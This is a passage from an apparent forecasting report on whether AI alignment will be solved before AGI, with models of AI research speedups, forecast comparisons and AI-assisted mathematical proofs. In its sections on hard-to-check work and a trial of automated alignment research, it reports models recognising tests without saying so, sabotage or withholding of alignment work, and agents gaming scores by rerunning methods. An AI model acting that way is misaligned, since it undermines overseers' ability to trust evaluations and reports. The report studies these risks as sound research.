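The calculations so far give a year of research in 2030 the same weight as a year in 2005, which AI is making harder to justify. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were running AI agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. If AI makes research several times faster, people could do decades of work in a few years, and a median wait of 27 or 325 calendar years would be a large overestimate.

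A research clock accounts for AI speedups by measuring time in research progress. One research-year is the progress a field would make in a calendar year without help from AI. If AI makes research ten times faster, each calendar year contains ten research-years. The elapsed-time priors can stay the same if we read their scales in research-years. The effect on the race depends on whether AI speeds up alignment research and AGI research equally.

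### One speedup for both fields

Suppose that, from the start of 2027, alignment needs 30 more research-years and AGI needs 40. Without AI's help, alignment is solved in 2057 and AGI arrives in 2067. Now suppose that AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster from the start of 2031, when four research-years have passed. The remaining 26 research-years for alignment then take 2.6 calendar years, and the remaining 36 for AGI take 3.6. Alignment is still solved first, in 2033, but AGI arrives in 2034, so the lead shrinks from ten years to one.

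The general proof is short:

1. Let R(t) be the number of research-years that pass in the next t calendar years. As long as research never stops completely, R(t) always increases.
2. Alignment needs S research-years and AGI needs A. Alignment's date is the moment when R(t) reaches S, and AGI's date is the moment when R(t) reaches A.
3. An increasing quantity reaches the smaller of two numbers first. Alignment therefore comes first if S is less than A, whatever the shape of R(t).
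4. The race probability is the probability that S is less than A, and R(t) does not appear in it.

The estimate doesn't require knowing R(t) in advance, and R(t) can speed up by any amount. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) uses a simple model in which AI's research ability improves in proportion to its current level, so progress is exponential. If alignment research sped up just as much, the independent priors would still give alignment a 66% chance of coming first under Laplace's rule and a 52% chance with a first-trial probability of 1/300.

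This doesn't conflict with the effect of a shared pace, which raised the figure under Laplace's rule from 66% to 72%. That calculation kept both calendar forecasts fixed, so the shared pace had to replace the separate uncertainty about each field's hazard rate. Using the research clock keeps that uncertainty and changes the calendar forecasts.

A common speedup does affect the odds within a fixed number of calendar years, because it changes the calendar forecasts. If both fields ran ten times faster from today, the next ten years would contain 100 research-years. The chance that alignment comes first, given AGI within ten calendar years, would then equal the chance that the original priors give for alignment coming first, given AGI within 100 years. Under Laplace's rule it rises from 14% to 48%, and at 1/300 from 1.5% to 12%. Early AGI is therefore less worrying if the cause is a speedup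 in all research.

The proof assumes that progress in each field depends only on its research clock, but some steps take calendar time however fast the research goes. For example, engineers need months or years to build a data centre and connect it to a power supply. If AGI depends more on such steps than alignment does, alignment gets extra research-years. If alignment research has to include a six-month test of an AI system, the effect would be the opposite. The shorter lead is also a practical problem, because developers may not manage to adopt in one year a method they could easily have adopted in ten.

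### A speedup that favours one field

A differential speedup, meaning one that is larger for one kind of research than for the other, can change the order. Suppose that AI will automate much of research at some unknown date. Until then, alignment has a hazard rate of s per year and AGI a rate of g. Automation arrives at a rate of k per year, after which alignment's hazard rate is m_S times higher and AGI's is m_A times higher. The race probability follows in three steps:

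1. At first there are three possible events: an alignment solution, AGI and automation. The chance that each comes first is its share of the total rate, so alignment comes before the other two with probability s/(s + g + k).
2. Automation comes first with probability k/(s + g + k). The hazard rates are then m_S s and m_A g, and alignment comes before AGI with probability m_S s/(m_S s + m_A g). The time already spent makes no difference, because constant hazard rates have no memory.
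3. Adding the two routes gives

race probability = s/(s + g + k) + [k/(s + g + k)] × m_S s/(m_S s + m_A g).

If m_S and m_A are equal, they cancel and the expression simplifies to s/(s + g), the formula for two known rates, as in the earlier case of a common speedup.

This example uses g = 0.139, which gives AGI a five-year median if nothing speeds up, and k = 0.5, which means an average wait of two years for automation. For alignment, the table uses rates of 1/27, the current estimate under Laplace's rule, and 1/325, the current estimate at 1/300.

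| Alignment research speeds up | AGI research speeds up | s = 1/27 | s = 1/325 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 times | 21% | 2.2% |
| 3 times | 10 times | 11% | 1.0% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 40% | 5.8% |

Only the ratio of the two speedups matters, so speedups of 3 and 10 give the same answer as 30 and 100. Once automation has arrived, alignment's odds of coming before AGI are m_S/m_A times what they would have been without it. The speedups make no difference if alignment or AGI arrives before automation. With s = 1/27, alignment has a 5.5% chance of coming before both AGI and automation, and AGI has a 21% chance of coming before both alignment and automation. The probability that alignment comes before AGI therefore stays between 5.5% and 79%, whatever the ratio.

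The sooner automation comes, the more the ratio matters. The 11% and 40% in the table assume an average wait of two years. They become 16% and 30% if the average wait is ten years, and 7% and 47% if automation has already begun.

The 21% is slightly higher than the 18% that Laplace's rule gave with the same AGI forecast, because the table treats alignment's hazard rate as known. We can make the rate uncertain by drawing it at random, as the shared-pace simulation did:

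```python
s = rng.exponential(1/27, 1_000_000)
g, k = 0.139, 0.5
for mS, mA in ((10, 10), (3, 10), (10, 3)):
    p = s/(s+g+k) + k/(s+g+k) * mS*s/(mS*s + mA*g)
    print(p.mean())   # about 0.18, 0.10, 0.33
```

Uncertainty about the hazard rate lowers all three results, and the largest falls the most. A high rate raises the probability that alignment is solved before AGI by less than an equally low rate reduces it, because that probability cannot exceed 100%.

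### Counting the speedup once

Many published AGI forecasts already allow for AI that speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project, for example, bases its dates partly on how much AI speeds up programmers. When combining a research clock with such a forecast, it is easy to make the mistake of counting the speedup for AGI but not for alignment. This happens when a forecaster takes the AGI date from the forecast and gives alignment only ordinary calendar years to meet it.

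Suppose AGI is forecast to arrive in five years, with research running ten times faster for the last two. If alignment research speeds up equally, it gets 3 + 2 × 10 = 23 research-years. With c_S = 27, the chance of a solution by then is 23/50, or 46%. Ignoring the speedup and counting five ordinary years gives 5/32, or 16%. With c_S = 325, the chance is 6.6% with the speedup and 1.5% without it.

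The opposite error is to add research-years for alignment when the forecast does not allow for any speedup. Five years is then the time AGI would take at the old pace, so a speedup also makes AGI arrive sooner. If research becomes ten times faster after three years, the remaining two research-years of work on AGI take 0.2 calendar years. AGI arrives after 3.2 years, and alignment has had 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 5 research-years by then. The chance of a solution is 16%, the same as without a speedup.

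| The five-year forecast | AGI arrives after | Solved by then, if alignment speeds up 10 times | Solved by then, if alignment speeds up 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already includes the speedup | 5 years | 46% | 25% |
| Leaves the speedup out | 3.2 years | 16% | 12% |

The two-phase model's results also depend on what the five-year median includes. The figures of 21%, 11% and 40% come from treating it as a forecast of research at the old pace, so adding automation and a tenfold speedup cuts AGI's median to 1.7 years. If the five-year median already includes automation, g has to fall to 0.022 to keep the median at five years. That value implies a median wait of 31 years for AGI if AI never sped up research. The next table compares the two readings of the forecast, with a tenfold speedup in AGI research in every row.

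| Alignment research speeds up | s = 1/27, forecast leaves automation out | s = 1/27, forecast includes it | s = 1/325, forecast leaves automation out | s = 1/325, forecast includes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 21% | 63% | 2.2% | 12% |
| 3 times | 11% | 36% | 1.0% | 4.4% |
| Not at all | 7% | 19% | 0.7% | 1.9% |

The odds depend more on whether the AGI forecast already assumes automated research than on whether AI speeds up alignment research threefold or tenfold. Someone who expects AGI in five years only because AI will do most of the work believes that AGI is still decades of human research away. If AI speeds up alignment research by the same amount, alignment also gets decades' worth of research before AGI arrives. Treating alignment's rate as uncertain again lowers the 63% to about 50%, which is still far above the 18% for a forecast that doesn't assume automation.

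Published forecasts rarely include a date that assumes AI stops helping with research, so nobody can tell exactly which column applies. The AI Futures Project's dates clearly belong with the forecasts that include automation. The Metaculus medians combine the judgments of many people, who probably differ in how much acceleration they expect.

Research-years can also overlap with the evidence factors we used to update alignment's prior, so each cause should be counted only once. A forecaster who multiplies alignment's odds by five because AI tools have produced a run of good results, and then adds research-years for the same tools, counts those tools twice.

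### How much faster research has become

Estimates of today's speedup depend heavily on what people measure. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, cites two estimates in which researchers judged their own productivity. Staff at the AI company Anthropic put the gain at about four times, and respondents to METR's survey at about two. METR reports that both sources urge great caution, and an accurate experiment is very hard to run. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa instead starts from the amount of code. Anthropic reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI, and Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies that AI makes individual researchers more than twice as productive.

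OpenAI's count of agent-workdays is much harder to convert into a speedup, because an agent-workday may not be worth a human one. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed someone to step in at least once. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest, because the tasks AI cannot do become the bottleneck.

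In November, OpenAI published a more direct measure of progress, the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

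We should not set m_A to seven on this basis, because loss also falls when a company trains a larger model, so a steeper line need not mean faster research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem, two years of ordinary human research produced results all at once. If so, the recent fall in loss should be averaged over a longer period. At the new rate, loss falls by 0.117 in nine months. Adding the 0.044 from the two preceding years and spreading the total over the whole 2.75 years gives an average of 0.059 a year, which is 2.7 times the old rate rather than seven.

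Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and to be helpful, honest and harmless. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss. On a capability index, o3 scored 149 to GPT-4o's 127, largely because of reinforcement learning.

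The capability indices do not show the break of early 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use a longer answer. The indices do show earlier accelerations. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

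Some people have credited AI coding agents with a later acceleration at Anthropic, in late 2025. The blogger nostalgebraist doubts this in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled about a year later. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have adopted the same training technique later. If so, the acceleration came from a single advance in method and is little evidence of how much AI helps researchers.

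This evidence suggests that AI currently speeds up individual researchers at the leading companies by perhaps two to four times, and the field as a whole by less. None of it separates alignment from other research. Loss and capability scores measure only progress towards AGI, so we couldn't work out m_S from them even if we measured them perfectly.

### Work that is hard to check

The main argument that AI will speed up AGI research more than alignment research is that AGI research is easier to check. In an essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of work by how people check the results. In "number-go-up" research, they only need to see whether a score improved. In normal science, they check whether an experiment supports a hypothesis or a proof is correct. In conceptual research, as in philosophy, they can do little except think about the question. Research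 on making AI more capable includes a lot of number-go-up work. Alignment research includes many ordinary experiments, but also conceptual questions, which people have been much worse at agreeing on.

Tasks that are easy to check are easier to automate, because developers can train an AI on them by rewarding good scores, and an AI researcher can try hundreds of ideas without waiting for a person to judge them. Lermen gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, on which the best published score rose from about 20% in 2024 to over 85% by early 2026. A model might fake good behaviour, though it cannot fake a high score on a maths problem. When Anthropic examined the internal workings of its Claude Mythos Preview model during tests, it found signs in 29% of transcripts that the model recognised it was being tested, although the model mentioned this in only about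 1%.

This problem seems to be growing. In another METR note, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor used AI agents to examine 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. An automated researcher that improves a model's score on an alignment test may only have taught the model to behave well when it notices the trap.

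The volume of automated research makes human checking harder still. Lermen estimates that 10,000 AI researchers could produce about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, roughly 10,000 times as much as 1,000 people could read. If a score shows which ideas worked, nobody has to read most of it. But for a conceptual argument about what an AI should do when its instructions conflict, somebody has to judge the reasoning or trust an AI to judge it. Knowing when to trust an AI is part of the alignment problem.

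A small amount of uncheckable work can limit how much AI speeds up the whole field. Suppose three quarters of alignment research, measured by the time it takes people, becomes ten times faster, while the uncheckable quarter stays at human speed. Work that took 100 months then takes 75/10 + 25 = 32.5 months, an overall speedup of about 3.1 times. Even if the checkable part took no time, the overall speedup would be only four times. The threefold speedup in the tables above is therefore what we would expect if about a quarter of alignment research resists automation.

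Misjudged results lower the effective speedup further. If AI multiplies the number of apparent solutions by ten, but the share that are correct drops from one in two to one in five, correct solutions come only four times as fast. A deceptive AI could make this worse. Carlsmith warns that such a system might sabotage alignment research or withhold good work it could do. It would have less reason to interfere with research that makes AI more powerful.

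### A trial of automated alignment research

The best evidence that AI can speed up alignment research comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. They chose ten common failures with existing tests, including deception, flattery, power-seeking and giving in to users who try to get round a model's safeguards. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a way to train it out of a small open model.

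The agents worked in a loop. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the results so far, then proposed a training method and described it in a short paper. A second AI inspected the code for cheating. If it approved, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and a separate program scored the result on several tests. The score measured what share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed. The agents never saw the test questions. They continued for up to 48 hours or until they stopped improving.

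The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the agents had not been optimizing for, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, but this check could miss substantial losses. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and the methods still passed because the samples were small.

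For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and had up to eight hours to develop each one. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Five agents working for that long cost about $130 in AI fees, while a person's eight hours cost $1,200. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

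Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents could do so for two days. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 attempts and, because the scores were noisy, was partly luck. The 28 volunteers may not have been the strongest researchers in the field, either. The agents saved only a modest amount of time, since they needed most of a working day to surpass ideas that took people at most a day. Their main advantage was being cheap enough to run in large numbers.

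The same study includes a trial closer to how a company might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received little of its usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full alignment training. The weaker model did much of the measurable work of aligning the stronger one, although both scores came from an automated audit in artificial scenarios.

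These results justify assuming a high speedup for alignment work that has good tests, but this report counts alignment as solved only if a method works on AGI, and no test for that exists yet. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements would survive further reinforcement learning. They also expect harder failures to appear only when an AI works for days at a time. Each experiment would then take much longer than 30 minutes, so they think alignment may improve more slowly than capability. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier score. None of this cheating affected the reported results, but the agents made little effort to hide it, and agents that tried harder might succeed.

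### Choosing a ratio

There is also reason to expect alignment research to keep up with AGI research. Training a large model requires enormous computing power, and automating research does not supply more chips. If the need for large-model experiments limits AGI research, automation may speed it up much less than tenfold. Theoretical alignment work needs very little computing power, so AI that could do it well would not face this limit.

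Easy checking also gives capability research less of an advantage than it first appears. METR found that maintainers of software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. Capability research therefore also includes work that scores do not measure. Carlsmith adds that companies want to automate many other jobs that are hard to check, so they have a commercial reason to develop better ways of judging AI's work. Those methods could help alignment, though they might come too late.

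Carlsmith's strongest reason for optimism is that the automated experiments could help with the conceptual work. AI researchers could test ways of supervising other AIs, look for signs of deception and study how a model's behaviour carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. If this succeeded, the quarter of alignment research that stays at human speed in the example above would shrink. Reducing it to a tenth would raise the overall speedup from 3.1 to 5.3 times.

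OpenAI wrote in September that it could not count on alignment keeping pace with capabilities, and that more capable systems may be harder to monitor. Fortune (2026), reporting on that statement, wrote that many safety experts share this doubt. Their view deserves some weight, but it rests on the arguments above and not on measurements of the two fields.

AGI research seems likely to gain more than alignment research. The arguments about checking apply to alignment's central question of whether an AI will behave well when nobody can verify it, while companies are spending heavily to remove the limit on computing power. A reasonable range for the ratio of alignment's speedup to AGI's is 0.3 to 1. If the five-year forecast for AGI already includes automation, this range gives a race probability of 36% to 63% with s = 1/27 and 4.4% to 12% with s = 1/325. If it does not, the probabilities are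 11% to 21% and 1.0% to 2.2%.

Companies could narrow the range by measuring how much AI speeds up safety research and other research. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear whether AI has raised productivity more in safety teams or in other teams. They recommend that companies survey both groups and test AI on both kinds of research, and suggest randomised trials as a more expensive option. If safety researchers were working twice as fast and other researchers four times as fast, the ratio would be 0.5. If that ratio persisted after automation, the 21% estimate for equal speedups would fall to 14%.

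## Checking the estimate against forecasts and solved problems

The calculations above put the chance that alignment is solved before AGI anywhere from under 1% to over 60%, depending on the inputs. Readers can check any of these figures by comparing it with direct forecasts of which event will come first, and by testing whether elapsed-time priors predict anything about other unsolved problems.

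### Forecasts of which comes first

In April 2022, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 10% chance that someone would solve the control problem before the first AGI. Their median date for AGI was 2037, 15 years away. If the AGI forecast is exponential with that median, a 10% race probability requires c_S to be about 177. After 22 years of failure by 2022, that implies a first-trial probability for alignment of about 1/156 (156 + 22 − 1 = 177). This is inside Davidson's preferred range and close to his figure of 1/170 for mathematical conjectures.

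With the same first-trial probability, c_S is 181 at the end of 2026. Under the five-year AGI forecast, the race probability is about 4%. Almost all of the drop from 10% comes from the earlier AGI date. The probability for alignment alone should be even lower, because the control problem is broader than alignment.

More recent Metaculus questions bear only indirectly on whether alignment or AGI will come first. In mid-2026, Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges of* gave a 1% chance that the company would announce by the end of June 2027 that it had solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. Laplace's rule gives a 3.6% chance of solving alignment in the next year, and a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives 0.3%. But the Metaculus question covers a single company and a harder problem, and OpenAI could make the announcement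 and be wrong.

Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029 will consider alignment* (2025) is a forecasting question about the share of experts who will regard the techniques of that time as sufficient. The median forecast was 31% in 2025, with the middle half of forecasts between 16% and 52%, and had fallen to 20% by mid-2026. Fewer than 40 people had made a forecast, and they were predicting expert opinion rather than the probability that alignment will be solved.

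Surveys of researchers need the same care. In 2024, AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers for *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. They generally did not think that current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI, even though most expected AGI to be more than five years away. AE Studio says on its website that fewer than one in ten believe today's methods will succeed in time. A researcher who gave alignment a 30% chance of being solved first might also say that the field is not on track, so these answers are compatible with a wide range of probabilities. AE Studio also works on neglected approaches to alignment, so a finding that the main approaches are failing supports its case.

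### Risk by arrival date

Another kind of forecast seems to show that the odds improve the later AGI arrives. Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on* (2022) estimates the chance that AGI causes an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) for several possible arrival dates. In November 2025, the forecast was 50% if AGI arrives in 2025–2029 and 15% if it arrives after 2060.

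If AGI caused a catastrophe whenever alignment was unsolved, and never otherwise, we could subtract each risk from 100% to get the solution curve. The table compares the result with the elapsed-time priors at the end of 2025, when the scales were 26 and 324 years. It uses the midpoint of the time remaining in each period, which is 2, 9, 24 and 54 years away.

| AGI arrives in | Metaculus risk | 100% minus risk | Solved by then, Laplace's rule | Solved by then, 1/300 |
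|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029 | 50% | 50% | 7% | 0.6% |
| 2030–2039 | 28% | 72% | 26% | 2.7% |
| 2040–2059 | 16% | 84% | 48% | 6.9% |
| 2060–2099 | 15% | 85% | 68% | 14% |

The Metaculus curve starts far above Laplace's and then flattens. It gains 22 percentage points between the first two periods but only one between the last two, while Laplace's gains about 20 each time. Changing the scale c_S would not remove the mismatch, because under any prior of this form the odds of a solution after t years are t to c_S. Those odds are 27 times higher after 54 years than after two, while the odds implied by Metaculus rise less than sixfold over the same period.

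AGI could be safe without a solution to alignment, or unsafe despite one. Metaculus forecasters evidently thought safety without a solution was likely. In April 2022 they gave a 59% chance that superintelligence would turn out well, but only a 10% chance that someone would solve the control problem before AGI. If both figures are right, at least 49 of the 59 percentage points come from futures in which no one solves the problem before AGI.

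We can allow for this by supposing that AGI causes a catastrophe 36% of the time if alignment is unsolved and 5% of the time if it is solved. Laplace's curve then gives risks of 34%, 28%, 21% and 15% for the four periods, which are fairly close to Metaculus's forecasts from 2030 onwards. I chose the 36% and 5% to fit those forecasts, so the match isn't evidence for Laplace's rule.

No such choice works with a first-trial probability of 1/300. Even if a solution removed all the risk, a 28% risk in the 2030s would fall only to 25% after 2060. Someone who accepts both this prior and the Metaculus figures must think later AGI is safer for reasons other than a solution to alignment. For example, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* argues that if transformative AI arrives a decade later, governments and companies will have had longer to get used to weaker systems, and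 progress after AI research is automated will probably be slower.

It is also unclear who made the Metaculus forecasts. They appear under the heading "My Prediction", with no count of forecasters. The figure for 2022–2024 is also 50%, even though that period had already ended without AGI, so 50% could be a default setting. The 50% for 2025–2029 therefore deserves the least trust, although it accounts for most of the apparent improvement.

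In October 2026, the forecast on a separate Metaculus question, with 168 forecasters, was only a 1% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI. Both forecasts could be right if most catastrophes would leave people alive or take longer than five years. But because nobody would be left to score a correct prediction of extinction, forecasters also have little to gain from making one.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project expected the date to matter much less. In *Forecasting thread* (elifland, 2022), a few weeks before Metaculus opened its question, he put the risk of catastrophe at 60% for AGI between 2025 and 2030, 55% for the 2030s, 50% for 2040–2060 and 45% after that. The odds of avoiding a catastrophe therefore less than double between the first period and the last.

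His reasons come from the different ways in which things could go well, which together had about a 50% chance:

- Alignment turns out to be fairly easy (10%). Extra time then makes little difference.
- Researchers solve it through hard technical work, probably with help from weaker AIs (20%). Extra time helps, but a later AGI might come with less time to study powerful systems.
- Researchers do the same hard work, while governments and companies coordinate to slow AI down (20%). A later AGI probably means more warning incidents, but the companies leading by then might care less about alignment.

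The second reason is another argument against counting every year of research equally. None of these forecasts shows how much safer we would be if we delayed AGI. A world in which AGI takes until 2060 probably differs from ours in many ways, such as how hard AGI is to build, and those differences could explain some of its lower risk.

### A test on mathematical conjectures

Agreement with other forecasters is weak evidence that elapsed-time priors work. Mathematical conjectures are a better test because they have a known starting date and usually a clear end. In November 2022 the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which studies forecasting, built a dataset of 206 conjectures for such a test. It started with Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in mathematics, left out those with too little written about them, and estimated when each of the others was first posed.

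Laplace's rule gives a 20-year-old conjecture a 1/22 (4.5%) chance of being solved in the next year, and a 100-year-old one a 1/102 (1%) chance. The institute used these probabilities to simulate how many of the 206 conjectures mathematicians would solve.

| Years from November 2022 | Conjectures solved, 90% range | Conjectures solved, 98% range |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6–16 | 4–18 |
| 5 | 11–24 | 9–27 |
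| 10 | 23–40 | 20–43 |

The institute planned to count the solutions after each period and become more sceptical of the rule if the number was far outside the range. The first count was due in November 2025, but the institute does not seem to have published it. It also suggested a quicker test: counting how many problems on the 2015 version of Wikipedia's list mathematicians have solved since.

Counting the conjectures solved over five years could help a forecaster choose between Laplace's rule and a semi-informative prior. The middle of the range under Laplace's rule is about 17 solutions. A semi-informative prior with Davidson's first-trial probability of 1/170 predicts fewer than five, because it adds 168 years to the scale of every conjecture.

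Even if Laplace's rule scored well on these conjectures, that would only weakly support using it on alignment. The rule is too optimistic about new problems, and this flaw matters much less for conjectures that have been open for many decades. The ranges in the table are also too narrow, because the simulation treats the conjectures as independent. A new technique can settle several at once, so the 206 conjectures provide much less evidence than 206 independent ones would.

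### When the method of research changes

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The same work proved a more general version of the hypothesis, so one method settled two related problems.

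By the start of 2026, mathematicians had gone 166 years without proving the Riemann hypothesis. Laplace's rule puts the chance of a proof in 2026 at 1/168, or 0.6%. If the chance of a proof in the first year is instead set at 1/170, the chance in 2026 is 1/336, or 0.3%.

One surprising success does not refute the rule. Among hundreds of conjectures, some will be settled in any given year, and we are looking at this one because it was settled. A fairer test uses a group of problems chosen in advance. The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, and six were still open at the start of 2026. AI helped solve two of them that year, the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow in September and the Riemann hypothesis in November. Even if we count failures only from 2000, Laplace's rule gives each problem a 1/27 chance of being solved in 2026, and the chance of two or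 more solutions is about 2%. Most of the problems are decades older than the prize, so the true figure is lower.

The rule did badly because it treated 2026 as one more year like those before it. The earlier failures were good evidence of how hard these problems were for mathematicians without AI, but much weaker evidence of how hard they would be with it. If AI made mathematical research ten times faster, mathematicians would solve 23 to 40 of the institute's conjectures in one year, the number Laplace's rule predicts they would solve in ten years.

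A speedup can also make a poor prior look accurate. Suppose that 1/170 was the right first-trial probability, but that AI let mathematicians do about 20 years' worth of research in the five years to November 2027. They would then solve about 17 of the conjectures, and the five-year prediction from Laplace's rule would be right by coincidence. The three-year count is a cleaner test because it ended before the breakthroughs of 2026.

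Direct forecasts can also miss a change of method. In late 2020, Metaculus forecasters gave AI an 80% chance of largely solving protein structure prediction before 2031, or about 15% a year, but DeepMind's AlphaFold did so almost immediately.

### How much carries over to alignment

The low race probabilities for alignment depend on the assumption that failed for mathematics, namely that the coming years will resemble the years of failure. A forecaster can allow for a sudden change by giving it a probability of its own. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI transforms alignment research as it has mathematics, and that alignment would then have even odds of coming before AGI. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and AGI five years away, the race probability rises from 2.1% to

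0.9 × 2.1% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.9%.

The estimate is 5.6% with a first-trial probability of 1/1000. Most of that total now comes from the chance of a transformation, so the guess about that chance matters more than the original prior. That chance should replace any extra research-years counted for the same AI progress.

The results in mathematics do not justify a figure much higher than 10%, because AI could have its work checked by computer there, an advantage it mostly lacks in alignment. Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the 17-million-line proof with several proof-checkers the next day, which no person could have done by reading. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*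 (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge called his attempt at a readable version an "unreadable travesty of slop" and that it ran to more than 250,000 pages.

Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that even when a proof has been checked in Lean, experts still have to make sure that the statement proved is the one they meant. This is manageable for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement is short and mathematicians have agreed on it for generations. Nobody has an equally precise statement of what it means for an AI to pursue its developers' intentions, and writing one could be a large part of solving alignment. A theorem about alignment would also describe a mathematical model of an AI, which might differ from the real system in some way that matters.

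Without a proof, researchers have to rely on experiments, which cover only the situations they test. AI can already speed up the parts of alignment research that have good tests, as the trial with automated researchers showed. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as their models improve, and he thinks this may be enough. If he is right, alignment might not need a breakthrough like the one in mathematics. But developers cannot test the last step, to AGI itself, in advance.

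## Using the estimate to choose a strategy

The choice of strategy depends on how much each available action would change the race probability. At the same cost, an action that raises it from 2% to 5% is better than one that raises it from 60% to 62%. An estimate of 2% is therefore not enough, by itself, to justify either giving up on alignment research or giving it far more money.

### What a small improvement is worth

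When both hazard rates are constant, the odds that alignment comes first are s to g. Making alignment research 1% faster raises those odds by 1%, and so does slowing the approach to AGI by 1%. Either change raises the race probability P, written as a fraction, by about P(1 − P) percentage points.

| Race probability | Gain from a 1% improvement | New probability if alignment research doubles its speed |
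|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 points | 3.9% |
| 18% | 0.15 points | 31% |
| 50% | 0.25 points | 67% |
| 90% | 0.09 points | 95% |

A small improvement helps most when the odds are even, because it rarely changes whether alignment or AGI comes first when one outcome is almost certain. If someone is unsure how hard alignment is and thinks the race probability is equally likely to be 2% or 50%, about 93% of the expected benefit of a small improvement comes from the 50% case. It can therefore make sense to work as if alignment is fairly easy while believing that it may well be very hard.

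The two improvements raise the odds equally, but one may take more effort than the other. If speed is proportional to staff, then based on the 2023 headcounts quoted earlier, three more people would have made alignment research 1% faster, while about 900 people would have had to leave to slow the approach to AGI by 1%. Governments have easier ways to slow AI, since one rule can bind every company.

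The two kinds of improvement are easier to compare with an elapsed-time prior and a fixed deadline. Suppose AGI will arrive in exactly five years. The chance that alignment is solved by then is 5/(c_S + 5).

| | c_S = 27 | c_S = 325 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 15.6% | 1.5% |
| AGI arrives one year later | 18.2% | 1.8% |
| Alignment research runs twice as fast | 27.0% | 3.0% |

At the Laplace scale of 27, the extra year adds 2.6 points and doubling the speed adds about 11. Doubling the speed adds more because it provides five additional research-years instead of one, the same as a five-year delay. At a scale of 325, the extra year adds only 0.3 points.

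A year of delay helps more if it comes after AI has started speeding up alignment research. In the earlier example, where research runs ten times faster for the last two of five years, alignment gets 23 research-years and has a 46% chance of being solved at c_S = 27. An extra year before the speedup raises this to 47%, while an extra year after it raises it to 55%. The 55% figure assumes that developers hold AI at that level for a year and keep using it for alignment research.

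### Which AGI dates to plan for

A plan should weight each possible AGI date by its probability multiplied by the difference one can make if AGI arrives then. The table uses the earlier example, in which AGI is equally likely to take 2, 5 or 15 years and c_S = 27.

| | AGI in 2 years | AGI in 5 years | AGI in 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that alignment is solved by then | 7% | 16% | 36% |
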